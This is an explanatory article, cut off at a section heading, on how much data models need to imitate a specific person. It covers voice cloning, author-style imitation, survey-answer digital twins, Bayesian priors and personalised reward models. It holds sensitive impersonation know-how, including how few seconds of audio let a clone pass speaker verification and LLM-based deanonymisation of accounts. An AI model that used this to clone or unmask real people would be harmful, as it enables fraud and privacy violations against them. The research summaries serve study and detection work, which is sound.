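# How Much Data a Model Needs to Emulate a Particular Person

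## What emulating a person means and how it is measured

A model emulates a person when it produces speech, text, answers or choices meant to match that person's. Voice-cloning systems read out any text in a chosen speaker's voice. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, write messages in a chosen author's style or fill in a questionnaire on someone's behalf. When researchers give a language model data about a real person and ask it to answer as that person would, they call the result a digital twin. The personal data budget is the amount of material the model receives from the person, which may be measured in seconds of audio, words, survey answers or recorded choices.

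Studies of emulation copy different things and judge the copies in different ways, so the amounts of data they report can seem contradictory. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, made each clone from two recordings totalling a few seconds, and listeners judged the clone and the original to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, and it predicted that person's answers to new questions with an accuracy of 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the 500 answers appeared to add almost nothing.

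### What there is to copy

Voice is the timbre, pitch, rhythm and accent of a person's speech. Prose style is the habits of vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation that stay fairly stable in a person's writing, whatever the subject. Preferences are what a person likes, believes or claims to want. Decisions are what a person does when the choice has consequences, such as making a purchase, playing a chess move or splitting real money.

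The distinction between preferences and decisions shows up in data. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The transcripts helped a model predict survey answers about politics, religion and family, but not what the same people did with money in economic games.

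Emulating a person's style is also different from emulating their opinions. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates what a person says (opinions, memories, reasoning) from how they say it (vocabulary, tone, syntax). *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in several imitations of one volunteer, built from ten years of private messages. Further training on the messages helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up relevant old messages helped most with questions of opinion. According to *HumanLM* (2026), most existing user simulators reproduce surface language but miss the underlying beliefs.

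Copying a person is also different from serving one, a distinction Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) make in *Who are you?*. An assistant that has learned that its user hates long emails can serve that user without writing like them.

### Software, judges and held-out answers

Software compares an imitation with the original by way of embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers that stands for a voice or a writing style, and a trained network computes it from a recording or a text. Treat two such lists as vectors $a$ and $b$, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

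$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Judging whether an imitation succeeds requires a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set theirs using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. They paired some reviews by the same author and others by different authors, and found that a cosine distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.2648 best separated the two kinds of pair. Same-author pairs averaged 0.1967 and different-author pairs 0.3713. An imitation counts as a success if its distance from the real author's text is within 0.2648. Software that verifies speakers by voice works on the same principle.

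When people judge a clone, the result depends heavily on the question they are asked. Barrington and colleagues asked some listeners whether two clips came from the same person, and others whether a single clip was real or AI-generated. The answers can differ because a clone can sound like the right person and still sound artificial. The researchers also included pairs of real people with similar voices, because a listener who always answers "same" would accept any clone.

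How well the judge knows the target matters just as much. In the study by Guo and colleagues, five strangers who had read a basic profile of the volunteer picked some machine-written replies over the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real ones most often. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is unsurprising. Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, in which the judge chats live with both the target and an impersonator for up to ten minutes, then has to say which is which.

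The remaining kind of test needs no judge of likeness. Researchers withhold some of the person's answers or choices from the model (held-out items) and check whether it can predict them. The format of the test affects the score. Du and colleagues found that recognising a person's reply was easier for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, than producing one. It picked the person's real reply from four candidates 71.2% of the time. When it had to write the reply itself, and GPT-5 also served as the judge that chose between that text and three decoys, its score fell to 48.5%.

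### Why one pass does not imply another

Software scores are faster and less expensive to collect than listeners' ratings, but a network that is better at telling speakers apart does not necessarily match those ratings more closely. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared speaker-verification networks trained under 35 different conditions, measuring how often each confused speakers and how closely its similarity scores followed human ratings. The rank correlation between error and agreement was +0.07, essentially no relationship. Verification requires only a decision about whether two voices belong to the same person, while listeners grade resemblance, so a network can become very good at verification by using differences that don't matter to listeners. The ratings covered pairs of different real speakers,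 not clones, so the result is only indirect evidence about cloning.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using about 20 seconds of audio for each. Listeners rated the clones as less like the originals for the accented speakers than for the standard speakers. Five embedding models showed no such difference once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's own recordings vary. Part of the reason may be that widely used embeddings mainly reflect timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm, as Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*.

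In prose, by contrast, software is often harder to fool than human readers. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that imitations a model writes from a prompt generally fail authorship verification. Yet Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments in which human readers failed to spot such imitations. Automated measures also disagree with one another. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, scored 1,000 imitations of 50 bloggers with a neural authorship model, a language model acting as judge, and a count of common function words. No two of the three scores correlated above 0.07. The judge used a checklist of each blogger's stylistic traits, and a caricature can score higher on such a test than the original. Imitations written from a summary of the blogger's style matched 54% of the checklist, compared with 43% for the blogger's own posts.

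Neither kind of acceptance is much evidence that a model can predict what the person would do. A listener may mistake a voice clone for the speaker, but that gives no information about how the speaker would vote, because someone else typed the words. A twin that picks the right survey option may also write in a way that the person's friends would immediately reject.

### Getting the person into the model

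The simplest method is prompting, which means putting the person's material in the model's input with instructions to imitate them, without changing the model. Park and colleagues put whole interview transcripts into the prompt. When the archive is too large to fit, a search step can retrieve the few passages most relevant to each question. Guo and colleagues retrieved five at a time. Gupta and Ishihara chose prompting as the method a wrongdoer would most likely use because it takes little skill.

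Voice cloning commonly relies on an embedding, a compact set of numbers that represents the voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines a design in which an encoder network condenses the target's recording into an embedding and a decoder applies it to new text. A fixed-length embedding contains the same number of values whether the recording lasts five seconds or an hour. The networks of Chen and colleagues mostly used 192. More audio can make those values more accurate but cannot add new ones, so the benefit of extra audio may start to shrink early. Researchers can also fit an embedding by adjusting its values until a fixed model best reproduces what the person did.

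Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through additional training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on their volunteer's messages with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They had found that retraining the full model on the archive made it considerably worse.

Fine-tuning can also use other people's data, which makes it easy to misjudge how much data is needed from the target person. Park and colleagues gave an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) each participant's interview and survey answers, and it predicted 69.0% of held-out answers. They then fine-tuned it on other participants' data, including their answers to the questions used in the test. Accuracy rose to 75.2% with no additional data from the target person. The same training with only demographic facts about each person reached 62.2%, so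 other people's answers could not replace the person's own.

Every model that can emulate a person from a small amount of their data has first been trained on a large amount of data from other people. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained their networks on 5,994 speakers before giving them a new voice. A figure like "twenty seconds of audio" counts only what the target supplied and leaves out this earlier training data.

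### What counts as a good score

Suppose a survey respondent, Ana, answers 100 questions with three options each. Her digital twin, which has not seen her answers, predicts 70 of them correctly. We need to compare that score with others to know whether it is good.

Random guessing would match about 33 of Ana's answers. Choosing the most common survey answer to each question matches 60, without using any information about Ana. A demographic baseline, which predicts from her age, sex, education and party, matches 62. When Ana retakes the survey two weeks later, she repeats her earlier answer on 80 questions. This is her test-retest agreement, and researchers use it as a practical ceiling because it seems unfair to expect a model to match her answers better than she does herself. Dividing a score by that ceiling gives normalised accuracy.

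| Predictor | Correct out of 100 | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33 | 41% |
| Most common answer | 60 | 75% |
| Demographic baseline | 62 | 78% |
| Ana's digital twin | 70 | 88% |
| Ana, two weeks later | 80 | 100% |

The twin scores 88% of the ceiling, but this overstates how much it gained from Ana's personal data, because choosing the most common answer to each question already reaches 75% of the ceiling. The demographic baseline falls 18 answers short of Ana's own consistency, and adding her personal data made up 8 of them, or 44%.

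The invented numbers are close to real ones. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Park and colleagues report 35% for random guessing, 59.3% for the most common answer, 60.4% for a model prompted with demographics and 79.5% for retest agreement. The 88% also matches a real result. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report 71.72% for twins and 81.72% for retests, a ratio of about 88%, on a test where random guessing scores 59.17%.

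Guessing scores 35% in one study and 59% in another because the studies use different scoring rules. Park and colleagues count a survey answer as right only if it matches exactly. Toubia and colleagues give partial credit on numerical scales, where accuracy is one minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a guess that misses by one point earns 0.833, and someone who always answers 4 can never score below 0.5. An accuracy of 70% therefore means little without the scoring rule and the score that guessing earns under it.

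A very good model could in principle score above the ceiling set by a person's consistency with their own answers. If a person answers "yes" to a certain kind of question 90% of the time, more or less at random, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

### Accuracy and correlation

Accuracy measures how close the predictions are to people's actual answers. Correlation across people measures how well the model ranks them, for example by how much they trust banks or how much they would pay. Peng and colleagues give an example with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full data answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is identical, but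 only the full-data twins put the two people in the right order. In the study, the full set of answers raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 while accuracy barely moved. The extra data therefore helped modestly with ranking people but was of little use for predicting a particular person's exact answer.

Correlation can also mislead when it is computed across questions within a single person, because it is then usually much higher than across people. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that family matters than that taxes should double, and a model that has learned this can predict which statements a person will agree with more, without any information about that person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested digital twins with accuracies of 68% to 72%. The twins' correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about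 half the tasks they were no better than chance, but their correlations across questions were medium to large.

Group averages are even weaker evidence. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among participants would not change the average. A set of twins can therefore reproduce a poll's results perfectly without containing any information about any one respondent.

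### Converting between seconds, words and answers

Studies measure their material in different units, so some figures below are rough conversions, marked "about". English speakers say about 150 words a minute, and four tokens, the word fragments that language models read, make about three English words. The conversions use these two approximations or Gupta and Ishihara's figure of 700 words for four kilobytes of text.

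| Material from one person | Person's time | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice sample (Yang and colleagues) | 20 seconds | about 50 | about 65 |
| One product review (Gupta and Ishihara) | – | 700 | about 900 |
| 15 to 30 past posts or messages, with instructions (Du and colleagues) | – | about 700 to 1,000 | 900 to 1,400 |
| Interview transcript (Park and colleagues) | 2 hours | 6,491 | about 8,700 |
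| 500 survey questions with answers (Peng and colleagues) | 2 to 2.5 hours | about 22,000 | about 30,000 |
| Ten years of private messages (Guo and colleagues) | – | – | 1.16 million |

Participants take about 15 seconds to answer each survey question, based on the completion times that Toubia and colleagues recorded, so 500 questions take about as long as a two-hour interview. The survey gives the model more than three times as much text as the interview, but most of that text is the researchers' wording of questions and options, with a single choice from the participant after each.

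## Why a few observations of one person can go a long way

A model that has learned how people vary only has to estimate where a new person falls within that variation, rather than learn about them from scratch. Statisticians describe this with Bayes' rule. The model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the person might be like, based entirely on other people's data. Each observation of the person updates the prior to a posterior, which is usually narrower.

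### One trait, measured with noise

Take a single trait, such as how much someone likes detailed answers, on a scale where the population has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each observation of a person equals their true trait plus random noise with a variance of 4, so any single observation is mostly noise. If trait and noise both follow bell curves, then after $n$ observations with average $\bar x$ the posterior has

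$$\text{mean}=\frac{n}{n+4}\,\bar x,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1+n/4}$$

Someone who ignored the population and simply averaged the observations would have an error variance of $4/n$.

| Observations of the person | Variance with the prior | Variance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no estimate |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Without the prior, one observation gives a worse estimate than assuming the person is average. The posterior variance also equals $4/(n+4)$, so the prior carries exactly as much information as four observations. It therefore helps a model with one observation a great deal but hardly helps a model with a hundred.

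Returns diminish quickly. The first observation cuts the variance by 0.2, and the twenty-first by less than 0.007. The variance falls to 0.5 after 4 observations, 0.25 after 12 and 0.125 after 28.

Predicting the person's next answer is harder than estimating the trait, because the next answer has its own noise. Twenty observations remove five-sixths of the uncertainty about the trait but only a sixth of the uncertainty about the next answer, whose variance falls from 5 to 4.17. The noise in the answer is the same inconsistency that keeps test-retest agreement below 100%.

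### What a prior is worth in practice

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured the value of a prior on seven sets of survey and travel data. They fitted a population model to other people's choices and tested it on 100 new people per dataset. For Londoners choosing whether to walk, cycle, drive or take public transport, the population model predicted 71.1% of a new person's choices correctly without data on that person's earlier choices. A model with no population data predicted 21.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Adding facts such as age, car ownership and the purpose of the trip raised the population model's accuracy to 78.3%. Its lead over the model with no population data narrowed as more of each person's own choices became available.

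They also asked a language model to supply the prior, for example by estimating how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. This prior was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people, measured by the probability it gave to people's real choices. Most of its value came from knowing the kind of choice involved, and little from facts about the individual.

A prior is useful only if the model updates it properly. Xie, Liang and Raghunathan (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something like this updating whenever a prompt contains examples. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with simulated travellers who chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. Each traveller had one of five levels of preference for each of four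 features (departure time, duration, stops and price), which makes 624 possible travellers, excluding the one with no preferences. A program that exactly applied Bayes' rule predicted 58% of a traveller's choices among new flights after one round and 81% after five. The best off-the-shelf language model they tested reached 58% after five rounds, and most barely improved after the first. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%.

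Qiu and colleagues closed much of the gap by fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on the exact program's guesses, including its early wrong ones. Its accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 76%, compared with 61% when it was trained on the right answers. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later found that the traveller's likely preferences could be read more clearly from the middle layers of the network trained on the program's guesses than from the network trained on right answers.

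Newer models do much of this without special training. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that models that answer immediately still violate Bayes' rule, but recent models that reason before answering compute simple posteriors almost exactly. One model, when it could run code, also approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. The main task was to classify invented proteins, and the prompt gave the prior and every relevant probability. No such list of probabilities exists for people, so the harder part of emulation is now probably getting the prior right.

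### Traits the population model leaves out

The saving applies only to traits that the population model represents. *Few-shot learning*, the study of learning from a handful of examples, has a standard result about this. Suppose the data have $d$ features but people differ along only $k$ shared directions. A model learns those directions from $T$ other people with $n_1$ observations each, then fits a new person from $n_2$ observations. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (2020) shows that the error is at most of the order of

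$$\frac{dk}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_2}$$

Other people's data reduce the first term, and the new person's data reduce the second. Without using the shared directions, the error would be of the order of $d/n_2$. If there were 1,000 features and 10 shared directions, the new person would then have to supply about a hundred times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

Most people presumably have a few quirks that the shared directions miss. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) models a person as a position along the shared directions plus a short list of individual exceptions. The amount of data needed from each person grows in proportion to both the number of directions and the number of exceptions. It also grows with the logarithm of $d$, because the learner has to identify which features the exceptions involve.

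A model that cannot represent the exceptions at all does worse. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) separates the error in placing a user within the shared space from the error in the space itself, and more data from the user can reduce only the placement error. In the one-trait example, a model that assumes everyone is identical has a prior variance of zero, so no number of observations will change its estimate.

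### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, apply these ideas to reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would prefer them. A standard reward model gives a response the same score for every user. Suppose 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of users dissatisfied every time, and giving each response in proportion to its support leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

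Their alternative gives each person $h$ a personal score for response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$r_h(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),w_h\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,y)\,w_{h,i}$$

The features $\phi$ are $d$ numbers that describe the response and are the same for everyone. The weights $w_h$ record how much this person likes or dislikes each feature. The probability that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r_h(x,y)-r_h(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

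For example, suppose response A scores 1 for brevity and 0 for humour, and response B scores the reverse. A person with weights of 2 for brevity and 0.5 for humour scores A 1.5 points higher than B and has an 82% probability of preferring it. For someone with weights of −1 and 1, the probability is 12%.

In training, many raters compare pairs of responses, and the model learns the features and every rater's weights together. The raters don't have to explain their choices, but the data must record who made each one. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the model fits only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Reward factorisation, a method from the same year, has the same structure, and Maia4All uses a related approach for chess players.

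### Why other people's data set a limit

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. There are $m$ raters who make $n$ comparisons each. $L_S$ is the average loss of a preference predictor $c$ on those comparisons, and $L_{\mathcal D}$ is its average loss over everyone. Proposition 1 limits the gap between these two averages. For any small number $\delta$, the chance that the gap exceeds the following limit is no more than $\delta$:

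$$\text{gap}\le\frac{g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,m\,g\,\left(V_{\text{within}}/n+V_{\text{between}}\right)}}{3m}$$

Here $g=\ln(2/\delta)$, and the loss on each comparison lies between 0 and 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of each person's average loss across people.

Only the variation within a person is divided by $n$, so with a fixed number of raters, the bound approaches a constant above zero as each rater makes more comparisons. The bound shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ as the number of raters grows.

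When the variance within a person is 0.04, the variance between people is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, sixty raters making 100 comparisons each give a bound of 0.062. Unlimited comparisons from the same raters would lower it only to 0.061. One comparison from each of 6,000 raters gives a bound of 0.008.

The proposition covers a predictor chosen in advance. A second result extends it to the predictor that training selects, with an extra term that grows slowly with the model's complexity. Neither result predicts how accurate the model will be for one particular person. But they do explain why thirty comparisons from a new user can't make up for a narrow set of raters. Those comparisons only set the weights on features that came from other people.

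Collecting very few comparisons from each person can also fail. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies a model in which people prefer whichever item is closer to their personal ideal, and everyone shares the same measure of distance. If each user makes far fewer comparisons than there are dimensions, we can in general learn nothing about that shared measure, even with infinitely many users. Learning it becomes possible when the items have a simpler, low-dimensional structure.

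### How many comparisons the method needed

Barreto and colleagues tested their method mainly on simulated people, so they could control how much people disagreed. They defined 13 properties of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated person liked or disliked each property, so there were $2^{13}=8{,}192$ possible people. Sixty of them supplied the ratings for a training set of 60,829 pairs of responses. The model had no access to the 13 properties and learned 32 features of its own. The researchers then adapted it to 500 new simulated people.

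| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Guessing scores 50%, and a reward model that treated everyone alike scored 62.6%. With five comparisons or fewer, personalising the model made it less accurate than that. A likely reason is that the fitting step, as Barreto and colleagues describe it, lacks anything like a Bayesian prior to pull a new person's weights towards the average rater's. After thirty comparisons the gains were small, although the estimate is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

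Simpler ways of personalising did not work. Fitting personal weights to features from a model trained without rater labels gave 62.9% after ten comparisons, about the same as the generic model. A more flexible network had too many parameters to fit and scored between 52% and 55%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, scored at chance with the ten comparisons in their prompts. Barreto and colleagues suspect that these models ignored the examples and chose the response they themselves rated higher. Results from Filbry and colleagues, who did not test this task, suggest that a current reasoning model might do better.

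These simulated people are an easy case because their preferences were the sum of 13 fixed tastes, they never contradicted themselves, and the test pairs resembled the ones used for adaptation. In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on real people's preferences stood in for the users. After 50 comparisons, the method matched or beat the generic model in most cases. But each reward model represents the average taste of a group, so this is still not evidence about individuals.

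### Identifying a person and emulating one

Identifying one person among eight billion takes $\log_2(8{,}000{,}000{,}000)\approx 33$ bits of information, since each bit halves the number of candidates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, use this figure to explain why a few ordinary facts can identify someone even when none is unique. A fact that is true of a fraction $p$ of people gives $-\log_2 p$ bits. The digital-rights group EFF calculated from the 2007 world population that living in Moscow gives 9.3 bits and living in the Beverly Hills ZIP code 90210 gives 18.2.

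The figure is easy to misuse. ITIF's *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011) objected to using it to argue that virtually all information identifies people. Bits from different facts add up only if the facts are independent, and real identification methods become less accurate as the group grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2024) gives the example of a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, and its model forecasts 21% in a group of 10,000. Even so, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes language models that search among millions of profiles and match anonymous accounts to people by their ordinary posts.

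Emulating a person requires producing answers that are in no record, whereas identifying them only requires finding a record that already exists. A birth date and a postcode may pick out one woman without indicating whether she would move abroad for a job. The 33 bits needed to identify a person are also far too few to contain their answers, since a hundred yes-or-no answers contain 100 bits if they are evenly split and unrelated to one another. Emulation from little data is possible only because people's answers are related and the population model has learned those relationships.

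A model can also emulate someone it cannot identify. In the flight task of Qiu and colleagues, five choices among three options can produce only $3^5=243$ different records, too few to tell 624 travellers apart. The exact program still predicted 81% of new choices, because many of the travellers it could not tell apart would pick the same flights.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theory works best if people differ along only a few dimensions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) builds its method on this assumption, but the evidence for it is mixed. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes preferences about chatbot responses with 15 named dimensions, such as practicality and authenticity. The largest accounts for only 2.5% of the variance in choices, and the fourth for less than 1%. These shares may be low partly because each dimension had to have a name, since unnamed statistical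 directions would capture more. *BayesBench* (2026) adds that real users may not fall into a few stable types.

A linear model can capture nonlinear preferences if it has the right features. One weight on length can't describe a person who likes medium-length answers, because a positive weight gives the longest answer the highest score and a negative weight gives it to the shortest. Adding squared length as a second feature fixes this, and a network that learns its own features can in principle find such combinations. But extra features mean more weights to fit from the same few observations. Moral choices may need this flexibility. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites an experiment in which exponential functions often fitted people's answers to dilemmas best.

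People's answers also change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Prediction error was 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones.

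Some of that instability is noise, which more observations will average out. Real change is a bigger problem because it makes old observations misleading. If the trait in the one-trait example drifts between observations by a random step with a variance of 0.01, the posterior variance never falls below about 0.2, which is its value after 16 observations of a fixed trait.

Finally, new situations have to resemble old ones. If a traveller's recorded choices were all between non-stop flights, they show how she weighs price against departure time but not how much she minds a stopover. When asked about a stopover, the model has to rely on the prior and will answer much as it would for other people with similar views on price. The same problem may explain why Park and colleagues' interviews helped to predict survey answers but not behaviour in games with real money. In an unfamiliar situation,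 a person may not even have a preference yet, because, as *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* points out, people often form their preferences while deciding.

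## Voice and prose imitation scored by software

Voice fits the theory in the previous section better than almost any other personal trait. Voices differ in a limited number of ways, nearly every second of speech contains evidence of those differences, and a cloning system can learn the range of human voices from thousands of hours of other people's recordings. Microsoft's VALL-E cloned voices from three seconds of audio in 2023, and OpenAI's Voice Engine did so from fifteen in 2024. Written style is harder to imitate. A language model can have 2,000 words by one author in its prompt and still produce text that authorship software does not attribute to that author.

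### How a system clones a voice

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSE-TTS*, describe a small English system that clones a voice in five steps.

1. The user supplies a clip of the target speaker, a transcript of the clip, and the new text for the clone to speak.
2. A codec, which is a network that compresses sound, turns the clip into 12.5 frames per second, each consisting of 16 codes. Three seconds of speech become about 38 frames, and 24 seconds become 300.
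3. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes the transcript and the frames and condenses them into eight vectors of 768 numbers each. The system also mixes in an embedding of 192 numbers from a separate speaker-recognition network.
4. The same transformer takes the eight vectors and the new text and predicts the new speech frame by frame, until it predicts that the speech should end.
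5. The codec turns the predicted frames back into sound.

During training, the system is given a clip of a person saying one sentence and has to predict the same person's speech in a different sentence. Repeating the clip's words wouldn't help, so training pushes the eight vectors towards whatever stays the same across both sentences.

How well a model can imitate a voice from a clip also depends on what the network has already learned from other speakers. Ma and colleagues trained several versions of the encoder, the part that condenses the clip, on the same 20,000 hours of speech. Speaker similarity on one benchmark was 0.400 when the encoder started with random parameters. It was 0.530 from the same clips when the encoder started as a copy of a network already trained to generate speech, and 0.564 with the transcripts added.

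Some systems omit the condensing step and treat the clip as the start of a recording that the model has to continue. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) report in *Alania-2* that a Turkish system their company sells originally worked this way, and that it skipped about half of every text when given clips of 20 seconds or more. Using the clip only as a guide to the voice and adding automatic checks on the output cut skipped words from 21.9% to 1.7%, with no change in speaker similarity on clean clips.

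### How software scores speaker similarity

Speaker similarity is the cosine between a verification network's embeddings of the clone and of a real recording of the speaker. A score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores that the same network gives to pairs of real recordings. Saygili and colleagues compared recordings of 13 people and found that a cutoff of 0.45 rejected 0.5% of same-speaker pairs and accepted 0.45% of different-speaker pairs. Their clones made from five seconds of audio averaged 0.56. If both tests used the same network, as seems likely, these clones would usually pass as the speaker, and clones made from longer clips would pass by a wider margin.

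Different verification networks give very different scores to the same audio. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, scored 674 clips from their largest model with three networks and got averages of 0.77, 0.94 and 0.87. Even the ranking of systems depends on the network. IndexTTS2 beat XTTS-v2 by 0.695 to 0.575 with the first network but lost by 0.885 to 0.923 with the second.

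The score also depends on which real recording the researchers use. If they use the clip that the system received, a clone scores higher for reproducing the microphone and the room as well as the voice. Mikheev and colleagues acknowledge that their model copies the acoustic quirks of the clip. The second network scored their model at 0.944 and one rival at 0.938 against that clip, but scored both at 0.951 against the average of four recordings of the speaker. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests of clip length by comparing each clone with a separate recording of the same person.

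Speaker similarity also does not measure whether the clone says the right words. Mikheev and colleagues' model tied with a rival for the highest similarity scores in their comparison, but a speech recogniser found errors in 5.76% of its words, compared with 0.74% of the rival's.

### Similarity and the length of the clip

The safest comparisons vary the length of the clip and keep the system and the scoring fixed. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (Turetzky and Adi, 2026) does this for three models with clips from 400 YouTube recordings. *MambaVoiceCloning* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is useful here because it tests several lengths, although listeners, not software, rated the similarity. Scores in different rows of this table are not comparable.

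| Study | Shorter clip | Longer clip | Where the gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikheev and colleagues | – | – | About 4 seconds |
| Kumar and colleagues (listener ratings) | 3.87 at 2 seconds | 4.03 at 8 seconds | 6 to 8 seconds |
| Turetzky and Adi, F5-TTS model | 0.538 at 3 seconds | 0.663 at 10 seconds | Still rising |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.378 at 3 seconds | 0.569 at 24 seconds | Still rising |
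| Saygili and colleagues | 0.56 at 5 seconds | 0.64 to 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds | 20 to 30 seconds, then failure |

The earliest plateau may be due more to the system than to voices themselves. Mikheev and colleagues trained their model with reference clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds, so it had no chance to learn to use longer ones, and it stopped improving when clips reached about the length of the longest in training. One of their three similarity scores fell sharply when clips were shorter than two seconds. They suspect the network that computes the speaker embedding doesn't work properly with so little audio.

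In the study by Kumar and colleagues, ratings rose from 3.87 at two seconds to 3.94 at four, 4.02 at six and 4.03 at eight. Each rating has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the differences between neighbouring lengths could be chance, although one would expect ratings to rise with length.

Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed curve of similarity against clip length. For each of 30 speakers, they used about the first 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds of one recording, and average similarity rose from 0.378 to 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569. The first two doublings each added 0.070 and the third added 0.051, so the gain per extra second of audio fell from 0.023 to 0.004. All 30 clones scored higher at 24 seconds than at three. The system condenses every clip into eight vectors regardless of length, so longer clips must have improved the values in those vectors.

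To isolate the effect of the eight vectors, Ma and colleagues always computed the separate 192-number speaker embedding from the full 24 seconds. The "three-second" clone therefore had some information from a longer recording. A clone made from only three seconds of audio would probably score lower, which would make the benefit of extra audio larger than the published curve shows.

Saygili and colleagues tested clips up to two minutes long, though with only four speakers. Similarity improved as clips lengthened to 20 to 30 seconds, but beyond that the generated speech became garbled. A speech recogniser got 47% of the characters wrong with a one-minute clip and 90% wrong with a two-minute clip. This limit is specific to that model, because other systems can use half an hour of audio.

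To use more audio, the company fine-tunes the model on one to five minutes of the speaker. Across four speakers, this raised average similarity from 0.65 to 0.77. For one speaker, however, training on 580 seconds gave a lower score (0.68) than training on 78 seconds (0.72). Saygili and colleagues suspect that the amount of audio matters less than whether the training and test audio come from the same recording session. They also warn against reading much into differences below 0.05.

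Judging by the curves, imitating a person's timbre requires somewhere between four and thirty seconds of their speech, depending on the system. Most of the improvement comes early in that range.

### Rhythm and intonation take minutes

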